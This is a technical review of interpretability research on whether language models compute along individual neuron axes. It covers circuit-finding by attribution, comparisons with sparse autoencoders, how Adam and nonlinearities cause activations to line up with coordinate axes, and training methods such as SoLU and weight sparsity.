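In these circuits, a neuron counts as a separate unit at each token position, so a five-token opening gives Llama 3.1 8B about 2.3 million candidate units. Ablating them one at a time would require a separate model run for each. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate each unit's effect, called its attribution, then rank the units and keep the top $k$.

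Let $v$ be a neuron's activation on the original sentence and $v'$ its activation on the partner. The simplest attribution multiplies the difference by the slope of the score:

$$(v-v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

A single backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all the neurons at once, but the slope at one point can give a poor estimate of a neuron's effect. Suppose that $v'=0$ and $v=2$, and that $m$ increases one-for-one with $v$ until $v=1$ and then stays flat. The neuron's true effect is 1, but its attribution is zero because the slope at $v=2$ is zero.

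Integrated gradients averages the slope over the path from $v'$ to $v$. In this example the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, which is correct. The method needs a backward pass for each point on the path, and both Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues used about ten points.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) went back to a single pass but changed the slopes by treating part of each nonlinear operation as a constant, fixed at its value on the current sentence. In a normalisation step, the constant is the scale factor. In an attention block, it is the set of weights that determine which tokens the block reads from. In $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$, it is the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ that multiplies $z$.

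For a gated neuron, RelP also halves the credit given to each reading. The neuron from the first section has a gate reading of 2, an ungated reading of 3 and a fixed factor of 0.88, so its activation is $0.88\times2\times3=5.3$. Multiplying each reading by its slope credits 5.3 to each, which adds up to twice the activation. Halving both credits makes them add up to the activation itself. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule a gated layer passes on exactly as much credit as it receives.

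Fixing the attention weights leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where a later attention head attends.

RelP's advantage over ordinary gradients varies between tests. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the effects of replacing activations, on sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. But they summed the attributions over each layer's whole output, so the correlations do not measure how well RelP ranks single neurons. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on five tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which evaluates circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. RelP and a method based on ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08, while two versions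 of integrated gradients had 0.10 and 0.16.

Researchers score a circuit by running the final ablations on the original model, whichever attribution method they used to pick the circuit's units. A worse method picks worse units, so the circuit has to be larger to reach the same score. Published circuit sizes are therefore upper bounds on the number of units needed, and comparing neurons with learned features is fair only if the search works equally well for both.

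### The early lead for dictionaries

Marks and colleagues ran their benchmark on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Each SAE had 64 times as many entries as its input vector had coordinates. Fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 "neurons" to recover half of it. To remove the behaviour, they had to ablate only a few SAE nodes but hundreds of neurons.

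In a footnote, they defined a neuron as any coordinate axis in the model's activations, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. Their comparison used the same three vectors as the SAEs, so it left out the hidden activations, where the symmetry argument applies.

The SAE circuits also relied on the reconstruction error, which was 1–15% of the variance. A single error node could carry everything the SAE had missed at one place in the model, so Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be compared fairly with a neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

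But the features were also easier to interpret than neurons, which made them useful for changing a model's behaviour. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They read through the 67 features in its circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to ablate, accuracy reached only 75.5%. To replace features, neurons would need to support this kind of work as well as give small circuits.

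### The same benchmark with hidden activations

Arora and colleagues reported the reversal at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. For each of the four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 other pairs to score it. They compared the hidden activations with the coordinates of the feed-forward outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream, and with SAEs trained on the same three vectors.

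Switching from feed-forward outputs to hidden activations accounts for the hundredfold reduction in the first section. Arora and colleagues found that the attributions of hidden activations vary more than those of outputs and include more extreme values, so the top few make up a larger share of the total. The highest-scoring hidden activations also came from layers throughout the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

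With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed that gap and produced the circuits of about 200 neurons mentioned in the first section. Those circuits use fewer than one in 10,000 of the candidates, and both their faithfulness and completeness are near-perfect. The same neurons also worked on sentences that were not used to choose them.

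RelP only slightly improved the circuits of SAE features from feed-forward outputs, and did not improve those from the residual stream. Part of the neurons' gain therefore came from a search method that suits neurons better than SAE features. A method designed for SAE features might put SAE features ahead of neurons again.

Hidden activations kept their advantage over the other coordinates when Arora and colleagues chose the neurons without the partner sentences, and when they ablated units to zero instead of the mean. The advantage also held in the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2. In the 2B model, hidden activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those from feed-forward outputs. Neurons were competitive with SAE features in both models, and increasing the number of SAE entries in the 2B model from about 16,000 to 65,000 made little difference.

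The neurons also seem to have sensible roles. In a 500-node circuit for openings like "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons responded to whether the subject was singular or plural, both at the subject and at the preposition after it. At the final noun, the important neurons were in the last layers and mostly related to verb forms. One of them fires before forms of "be" in several languages. Marks and colleagues had found roughly the same sequence with SAE features in Pythia-70M, where some features detected the subject's number and others promoted the matching verb.

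The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They still needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for someone to read through in an afternoon, as they could with a list of 200 neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced this question in a Claude model, using transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They attributed the combined score of the five most likely next tokens to individual neurons and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it.

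Of the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 by their descriptions and sorted these into six groups that matched the steps in the Claude study:

| Group | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | (no description given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | descriptions that mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

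They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

A single neuron in layer 23, whose description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals, had an especially clear effect. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same form. In most of them, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron seems to take part in the step from state to capital.

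Steering is good evidence that a neuron influences the answer, but it does not show that the 23 neurons are enough to produce it. Showing that would require ablating all the others, including the 234 that the researchers did not select. Choosing neurons by their descriptions also makes it more likely that the results will seem to fit a simple explanation. A fairer test would steer random groups of 23 from the 257 neurons, with the same freedom to choose the multiplier.

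The addition experiment involved less selection by hand. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose attribution separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 (an AUC of 0.1 separates them as well as 0.9, but in the opposite direction). One neuron in layer 28 received 3.7% of the attribution on average when the answer ended in 2, and essentially none otherwise. As a check, they also searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which should not matter in decimal addition, and found none. The descriptions of the last-digit neurons mostly mentioned numbers or dates in general and gave no sign that the neurons tracked last digits.

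For these case studies, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active at many token positions in every dataset and did not seem to provide task-specific information. This probably makes little difference to the agreement results, since mean ablation preserves a constant activation. But seven of the 12 appear in another experiment in the paper, in which the model infers a user's gender from a remark. Each received 3–10% of the attribution for non-binary users and more for the others. For six of the seven, this share separated the two groups almost perfectly. The difference could mean only that other neurons received more of the attribution on the non-binary prompts. Still, it is a reason to test whether these neurons carry information before excluding them.

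### Grouping the neurons automatically

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the sorting that had been done by hand. For each neuron in a circuit, their system records how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much that activation contributes to each likely next token. To compare two neurons, it takes the cosine similarity for each record, sets any negative value to zero, and combines the two values with a harmonic mean, so the neurons count as similar only if both records match. Cosines of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.53, while two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get zero. The system then groups similar neurons, and language models write and test a description of each group.

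The records cover the whole prompt because nearby tokens often do not explain a neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only for neurons in the first three layers. This may be one reason descriptions based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly miss its role in a particular circuit.

On the state capitals task, Arora and colleagues compared people's and language models' descriptions of eight groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin". They scored each description by how well a language model could predict the group's record from it. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.77 for the models' descriptions and 0.78 for people's. For outputs, it was 0.81 for the models' and 0.65 for people's.

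The groups themselves were less convincing, because the neurons did not fall into clearly separate ones. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer each item is to its own group than to the next nearest, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups. The labels may be useful summaries, but they are weak evidence that the model computes in groups like these. ADAG does not require the units to be neurons, so running it on transcoder features would show which kind of unit gives better groups and descriptions.

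### How much the small circuits prove

The result that 200 neurons suffice contradicts the belief that circuits made of neurons must be far larger than circuits made of learned features. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that models compute in neurons.

Even the view that computation is spread across neurons predicts that a feature as common as grammatical number will have its own neurons. The addition neurons broaden the evidence somewhat, but last digits are also common and useful to a model trained on a lot of arithmetic.

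Circuits can also be small when many features share the same neurons. Every neuron in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's toy network served many features, but tracing one feature would still give a small circuit. To find out how much neurons are shared, researchers would need to trace many unrelated behaviours and measure how much their circuits overlap. Arora and colleagues' results include at least one such overlap, a neuron in layer 30 that helps to distinguish sums ending in 1 in the addition task and English prompts in a task about antonyms. Both tasks ask the model to continue from "Answer:", so the neuron may do the same thing in each.

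The comparison with SAEs has two problems, one that may overstate the number of units SAEs need and one that may understate it. The SAEs were trained on feed-forward outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, so Arora and colleagues were comparing neurons at one place in the model with learned features at others. A dictionary trained on the hidden activations might need fewer than 200 entries. On the other hand, the SAE circuits could include error nodes, as in the earlier study, and each error node counts as one unit while carrying a whole vector.

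The scores also cannot detect units whose effects cancel. Suppose four neurons add 1, 1, −½ and −½ to the gap between "are" and "is". The total is 1, and the first neuron alone contributes 1, which gives it a faithfulness of 1. Ablating it leaves $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, which gives a completeness of 0. By these measures the first neuron is a perfect circuit, although the other three also affect the output.

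A rotation baseline would show how much such selection matters. A researcher would rotate the hidden activations at random, treat the new coordinates as the units, choose the best ones by attribution, ablate the rest, and rotate back before applying the output matrix. Arora and colleagues report no such test in the main text or appendices. Their comparison with feed-forward outputs is not a substitute because it changes more than the axes, since the outputs also have fewer coordinates and come after another matrix multiplication.

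The size of the rotated circuits is not obvious in advance. To a first approximation, a coordinate contributes its change between the two sentences multiplied by its slope, and rotating the axes doesn't change the sum of these contributions. The number of coordinates needed depends on the angle between the vector of changes and the vector of slopes. If the two were parallel, no small set of rotated coordinates would suffice, since it takes about 12% of them to hold half of a random direction's squared length. If they are nearly perpendicular, most of the contributions cancel, and a search can pick out the large positive ones. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, with a cosine of 0.05 between the two vectors, the 200 largest contributions in a random basis would add up to roughly the layer's entire effect. With a cosine of 0.3, it would take nearly 2,000.

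If the agreement task needed tens of thousands of rotated coordinates but only 200 neurons, that would be strong evidence that the model's computation follows the neuron axes. If a few hundred rotated coordinates were enough, the circuits would be small mostly because the task is easy and the search could choose among millions of candidates.

### Few directions spread over many neurons

Transformers can compute without relying on a small set of neurons. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave small transformers random weights and froze all their internal layers. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the final matrix, which turns vectors into token scores. Training could change how the network represented its inputs and outputs, but not the function each neuron computed.

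These networks, with two layers and a width of 1,024, reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and finding the value that follows a given marker in a long list. Zhong and Andreas attribute this to "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings steer the activations into a small number of directions where the random network already performs the right computation. They say the networks do not do this with sparse sub-networks. Describing the computation by its few directions could therefore be much shorter than listing the neurons involved.

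The neuron axes in these networks are as privileged as those in any other transformer, so the architectural claim can be true of a network while the computational claim is false. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee small neuron circuits like those in Llama 3.1 8B, which probably depend on training the feed-forward weights.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often fully trained models compute in this spread-out way, because its frozen neurons could not specialise. The random networks' solution also appears inefficient. At a width of 16, a fully trained network got 97.2% of the modular sums right and a random one 1.3%. When memorising arbitrary associations, fully trained networks stored 2.9 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 0.4 for the random ones. These results suggest that adjusting the neurons improves performance, but they do not show that a trained model would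 give each feature only a few neurons.

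## What makes activations line up with coordinate axes

A network whose activations gather along its coordinate axes may not compute along those axes. The residual stream is a good place to check this, because its axes have no special status under the symmetry argument, yet a few of its coordinates carry very large values in trained models.

### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers drew attention to these outliers in large transformers, where he found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* investigates the cause in the 200-million-parameter model described earlier. The kurtosis of that model's residual stream was far above 3, the value for a bell curve.

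High kurtosis can come from very few coordinates. If 1,279 of 1,280 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the last one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. This is evidence that one axis is unusual, but not that the other 1,279 are meaningful.

The researchers first suspected layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block. The standard version subtracts the coordinates' average and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, both of which depend on the choice of axes. They replaced it with a version that divides the vector by its root mean square and applies a single learned scale, which works the same way however the axes are rotated. The new models performed just as well, and their activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

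Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers took a trained model with the new normalisation and applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. This spread the large features over all the coordinates. The rotation changed the loss, which had been about 3.02, by much less than a different random seed would.

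Rounding could still matter during training, which also requires calculating gradients, so the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. One used the same rotation between the residual stream and every block, and the other used a different rotation for each read and each write. Both learned essentially as well as an ordinary model.

| Model | Tails in the residual stream | Tails where the feed-forward layer reads it |
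|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Heavy | Heavy |
| One shared rotation | None (kurtosis about 3) | Heavy |
| A different rotation each time | None (kurtosis about 3) | Slight, mostly in early layers |

The extreme values followed the axes in which the model stores its weights, even when the residual stream used other axes. They almost vanished when each layer had its own axes instead of sharing one set. The models reached the same loss either way, so the extreme values look like a side effect of training. Alignment in the residual stream is therefore poor evidence that a model computes along those axes.

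### The optimiser as the cause

The strongest remaining suspect was Adam, the optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam gives each weight $\theta_i$ its own divisor:

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of the gradient's square, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

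On the first step, the fraction is the sign of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). If we ignore the minus sign and the step size, SGD moves the weights by (3, 1) and Adam moves them by (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves by (1, 1), but this step is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates, while SGD's step is still (3, 1). Adam's updates therefore depend on the axes in which the model stores its weights.

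*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reaches its conclusion about Adam by elimination, without training a model under a different optimiser. Two other researchers later compared optimisers directly by training a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but has no preferred axes. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD. Both runs reached the same loss, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

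This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in small models. Models trained with different optimisers might differ in more than their axes, but the rotation experiments make this less of a concern. Those experiments used the same optimiser throughout, and the outliers still followed the axes of the stored weights. It remains unclear how Adam produces the outliers. Its divisors make the axes different from other directions, but that alone does not explain why a few coordinates become so large. The two researchers also guessed that the outliers would survive a switch from Adam to SGD partway through training, because nothing in SGD would remove them.

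### Moving the nonlinearity's axes

Adam and the nonlinearity single out the same axes in a feed-forward layer's hidden activations, so one cannot tell from an ordinary model which of them causes any alignment. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, George Bird separated their effects by training networks with momentum gradient descent instead of Adam and changing the axes along which the nonlinearity acts. He also left out normalisation and drew the starting weights from a normal distribution, so that only the nonlinearity favoured any axes.

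A layer can apply its nonlinearity along different axes by rotating its vector, applying tanh (an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1) to each rotated coordinate, and rotating back. The nonlinearity is responsible for the alignment if the activations then gather around the rotated axes, but not if they gather around the neurons' own axes.

The method's name comes from an imaginary spotlight. Bird took two of the nonlinearity's axes and turned a unit vector $s(\theta)$ through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle, he counted the share of the $N$ activation vectors $a$ that fell inside a cone around it:

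$$F(\theta)=\frac1N\,\#\Big\{a:\ \frac{a\cdot s(\theta)}{|a|}\ge 0.9\Big\}$$

A threshold of 0.9 includes vectors within about 26 degrees of the beam. If activations cluster around the axes, $F$ rises each time the beam crosses one and falls in between, whereas it stays flat if they are spread evenly across directions. Bird repeated this for every pair of axes. He measured a layer with no activation function before it, so the clustering could not come directly from tanh squashing the values.

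In a network with 24 neurons in the measured layer, very few activations fell within the beam before training. After training, $F$ oscillated in step with the nonlinearity's axes. In some planes the oscillation covered about 90% of the dataset, while many others showed almost no oscillation, so the activations gathered around only some of the axes. In a network with ten neurons, Bird also tried random axes and the neurons' own axes. Neither produced an oscillation, though the neurons' own axes gave one small peak.

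These experiments show that the nonlinearity can cause alignment without Adam. But the activations do not always gather on the favoured directions. When Bird used an activation function whose favoured directions pointed to the corners of a simplex (a triangle generalised to more dimensions), the activations consistently pointed away from those directions.

The networks were all fully connected autoencoders, not transformers or language models. Bird trained them to compress and then reconstruct handwritten digits or small photographs.

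It is less certain whether the aligned directions had clear meanings. In a network trained on photographs, Bird hand-picked some that seemed to respond to sky and water, to vehicles, and to eyes. He inferred that one detected eyes because it responded strongly to dogs, frogs and cats, and suggested that it also responded to cars because their headlights look like eyes. One could probably find a similar explanation for many other patterns of response. Some neurons did not vary in this way between categories, and Bird calls the results preliminary.

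### Reading categories from signs

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla makes the much stronger claim that single residual coordinates in language models already encode meaning in their signs, and that their sizes show only how confident the model is. If so, researchers would not need to learn new directions.

Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through a model on its own and recorded the sign of each residual coordinate. For a category such as "animal", the method starts with 50 example tokens. If a coordinate is positive for a share $p$ of the examples and a share $q$ of the rest of the vocabulary, its score is $(1+|p-q|)/2$. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of the animal examples and 30% of other tokens scores 0.8. The coordinates that score at least 0.75 form the category's pattern, and the method rates a new token by how many of its signs match the pattern. Across about 175 categories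 and four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the patterns had average AUCs of 0.975 to 0.993, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for the best single coordinate.

The controls show that these patterns come from training. Every real category scored above the threshold set by random groups of 50 tokens. With random weights, two of the models had no category with a coordinate above 0.75, and a third model had 11 such categories. But these controls do not test whether the axes matter. Testing that would require repeating the measurements after a random rotation, and the patterns would probably still appear.

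If two vectors meet at an angle $\theta$, their signs match on an expected share $1-\theta/\pi$ of the coordinates after a random rotation. Unrelated vectors match on half the coordinates, and vectors 60 degrees apart match on two-thirds. With 2,560 coordinates, the width of Qwen 3.5-4B, these shares typically vary by only about one percentage point by chance. One could therefore distinguish related tokens from unrelated ones almost perfectly by counting matching signs in any set of axes.

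When Nalagatla kept only the signs of the final residual vector, the correct next token stayed in the top five 60–93% of the time, compared with 0% after shuffling the signs. If a vector's coordinates follow a bell curve, the signs alone have a cosine of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ with the original, so the correct token should often stay in the top five whichever axes are used. Heavy tails lower this cosine, so signs might even work better after a random rotation. Shuffling the signs destroys almost all the information in the vector, so it is a weak control.

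Nalagatla also found that a trained linear classifier raised AUC by only 0.018 over sign counting, and that a small neural network did no better than the linear classifier. But a linear classifier does equally well in rotated coordinates, so its success shows only that the categories are easy to read linearly.

In another experiment, Nalagatla flipped the signs of a category's coordinates near the end of the model while it was generating text. In most cases this lowered the scores of the category's tokens by 5 to 24 points, far more than flipping random coordinates did. The effect appeared only when about 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped, which suggests a direction spread over many coordinates more than a set of individually meaningful ones. The best single coordinate's score is the result most likely to depend on the axes, so it would be the most useful one to compare with results from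 rotated axes.

### Matching the patterns to neurons

*Bag of Dims* also links sign patterns to single feed-forward neurons. For this, Nalagatla generated 1,500 patterns without labels, each from a random token and the 20 tokens whose signs were most similar. He then compared each pattern with every write vector in the preceding feed-forward layer. A neuron counted as linked if its signs agreed with more than 70% of the pattern. The headline result is that up to 20% of patterns had a linked neuron, against 0% for random controls, but these two figures come from different measurements:

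| Model | Trained, large weights only | Trained, all coordinates | Random, all coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 20.1% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.7% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The 20% figure excludes coordinates where the neuron's write weight is small, but the random control includes the whole pattern. When both include the whole pattern, the result for Qwen is 5.9%, against 0% for the control.

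High agreement by chance is more likely when fewer coordinates are counted. A Qwen pattern has about 900 coordinates, and a random write vector agrees with 50% of them, give or take 1.7 percentage points. The best of 9,216 random neurons would still be far below 70%. If restricting the count to large weights left only 100 coordinates, about 14% of the patterns would have a linked neuron by chance. Without a random control for the restricted count, we can't tell how much of the 20% reflects training.

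The remaining 5.9% is reasonable evidence that some neurons write in the direction of a cluster of related tokens. Most patterns have no such neuron. The median best match in Qwen is 58%, only slightly above the roughly 56% that the best of 9,216 random vectors would reach. A pattern and a write vector that point the same way would also still do so if the residual stream were rotated. The links therefore support the claim that some neurons have clear meanings, but they provide little evidence about the residual stream's axes.

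To explain the other patterns, Nalagatla took a majority vote among the 200 neurons that agreed best with each one. In Qwen, the vote matched more than 70% of the signs for 99.9% of the patterns, with a median match of 79%. He reports no random control for this result, and choosing the best-matching neurons could produce it even if their weights were random. The best 200 of 9,216 random vectors would each match about 54% of the signs in a 900-coordinate pattern, and their majority vote would match about 87%. The trained neurons' median is lower, perhaps because their write vectors overlap.

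Nalagatla also applied the category test to the hidden activations. The best single neuron averaged 0.79 to 0.86, about the same as the best residual coordinate, even though each layer has 3.5 to 5 times as many neurons to choose from. But signs are a crude way to read gated neurons, because a neuron that is almost off still has a sign. In the first section's example, an activation of −0.2 would count as much as one of −5.3.

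In a later version of the work, *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) drop the claim about links to single neurons. They keep the results on hidden activations but call them correlational, and say they have not established that these neurons write the categories. They now compare the sign patterns with a sparse autoencoder on example tokens that neither method used to build its detector, and the sign patterns' lead over the best single autoencoder feature has fallen from 0.128 to 0.019 in AUC. They still report no test on rotated axes.

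### Different causes in different places

Alignment seems to have at least partly different causes in the residual stream and in hidden activations. The small transformer trained with SGD had nonlinearities in its feed-forward layers but no outliers in its residual stream, so the nonlinearities were not enough to align the stream. The activations in Bird's autoencoders aligned with the nonlinearity's axes, though the networks were trained without Adam. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were very different, and kurtosis and the spotlight measure different things.

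The nonlinearity and Adam may both contribute to the alignment of a language model's hidden activations with coordinate axes. Adam updates the read and write weights along the same axes that the nonlinearity uses, so part of the observed alignment with neurons could be a by-product of the optimiser. One could separate the two causes by training small language models with Adam and rotating the nonlinearity's axes away from those of the stored weights. The test should measure alignment in the inputs to the nonlinearity, because a ReLU alone raises the kurtosis of normally distributed values from 3 to about 5.4. The nonlinearity would be the main cause if the alignment moved with its axes, and Adam would be if the alignment stayed with the axes of the stored weights.

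The nonlinear step in a feed-forward layer applies to each neuron separately, whether or not activations line up with the neuron axes. If they do line up, that could add evidence that the model's features also lie on those axes. Bird's results make this plausible for small image networks. The evidence is weaker for language models, because most of the GPT-2 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied had inputs much like those along a random direction.

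## Whether training can force features onto single neurons

If ordinary language models already gave each feature its own neuron, a training method that pushed features onto single neurons would change little and should barely reduce performance. If the method changed the model a lot, a large drop in performance would suggest that spreading features out helps the model, as it does in the toy models when features are rare, while a small drop would suggest only that ordinary training doesn't push features onto single neurons. Researchers have applied this kind of pressure by changing the nonlinearity and by removing most of the weights.

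### The softmax linear unit

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual GELU with a function they called SoLU. If $h$ is the vector of inputs to a layer's neurons, then

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(h)_i=h_i\,\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so a larger fraction for one neuron leaves less for the others. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and loses 5% of its length. An input of (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and loses 75%. A feature spread over four neurons is therefore weakened much more than the same feature on one neuron.

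With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. This would be expected if ordinary models relied on features spread across neurons, but a function that shrinks most activations could also make a network harder to train for unrelated reasons. Elhage and colleagues suspected the second explanation and added a layer normalisation after SoLU. With this change, models from one layer up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) each performed like an ordinary model within 5% of their size.

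The researchers checked whether the neurons had become clearer by reading about 20 passages for each one, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60% in the SoLU models. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, which could easily be chance with 60 neurons from each model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

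The normalisation undermines what looks like a large change with no downside. After normalisation, a vector that SoLU shrank to a quarter of its length is as strong as one that SoLU left unchanged. The normalisation also cancels the sum in SoLU's denominator, because that sum divides every neuron by the same number. The model therefore behaves exactly as if each neuron had applied $h_i e^{h_i}$ by itself, with no competition. That function is still very steep, and an input of 4 gives about 80 times the output of an input of 1, so a strong feature on a single neuron drowns out features spread across neurons. When no such strong feature is present, the normalisation brings the spread-out features back to full strength.

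Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. But the main evaluation had used only the strongest activations from before the normalisation, where the unrelated features were hardest to see, so the 60% figure is probably too high an estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning. In a note added later, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about judging neurons in this way.

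Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread across neurons and recovered when the normalisation allowed them again. Elhage and colleagues consider this circumstantial evidence for superposition. That seems fair, since the normalisation may also have improved performance by fixing an ordinary training problem.

### Training with most weights at zero

A more drastic approach limits the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each update, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations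 at each point to be nonzero.

A neuron in such a model can read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream. It needs 500 weights to read a feature spread over 500 coordinates, but only one to read a feature that lies on a single coordinate. The limit also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to one residual coordinate. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible, and replaced the value of each switched-off node with its average over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. The nodes left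 on formed the task's circuit. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

The figure of 16 counts edges, the nonzero weights between a circuit's nodes, so it partly reflects the constraint itself. Forty neurons reading from 40 coordinates have 1,600 edges in a dense model, but only 100 if one in 16 weights is nonzero. A note by one of the project's researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, acknowledges that sparse weights naturally imply sparse circuits if one treats neurons and residual coordinates as the features.

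Circuits can even gain nodes while losing edges. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from vision transformers that had already been trained. In one of them, DeiT-B, the circuits then contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights but more nodes on average, although the increase in nodes was statistically clear in only two of four comparisons. This shows that having few weights is not enough to make a circuit simple. It does not contradict the OpenAI result, because a network can reorganise much less when weights are removed after training than when it is trained under the constraint.

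### How one model closes a string

The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read the token embeddings and write to two residual coordinates. One is positive at either kind of opening quote, while the other is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.

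Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first coordinate to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single quote more likely. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have 41 edges in the whole model, nine of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think they could have found the circuit without a task to guide them.

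Even in this circuit, two properties share one axis. The second coordinate represents "double quote" and "single quote" with opposite signs, as the toy models did with features that never occur together. One could also call this a single feature with two values, and the circuit fits both descriptions equally well. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on ordinary code and found that only some had exactly one meaning there.

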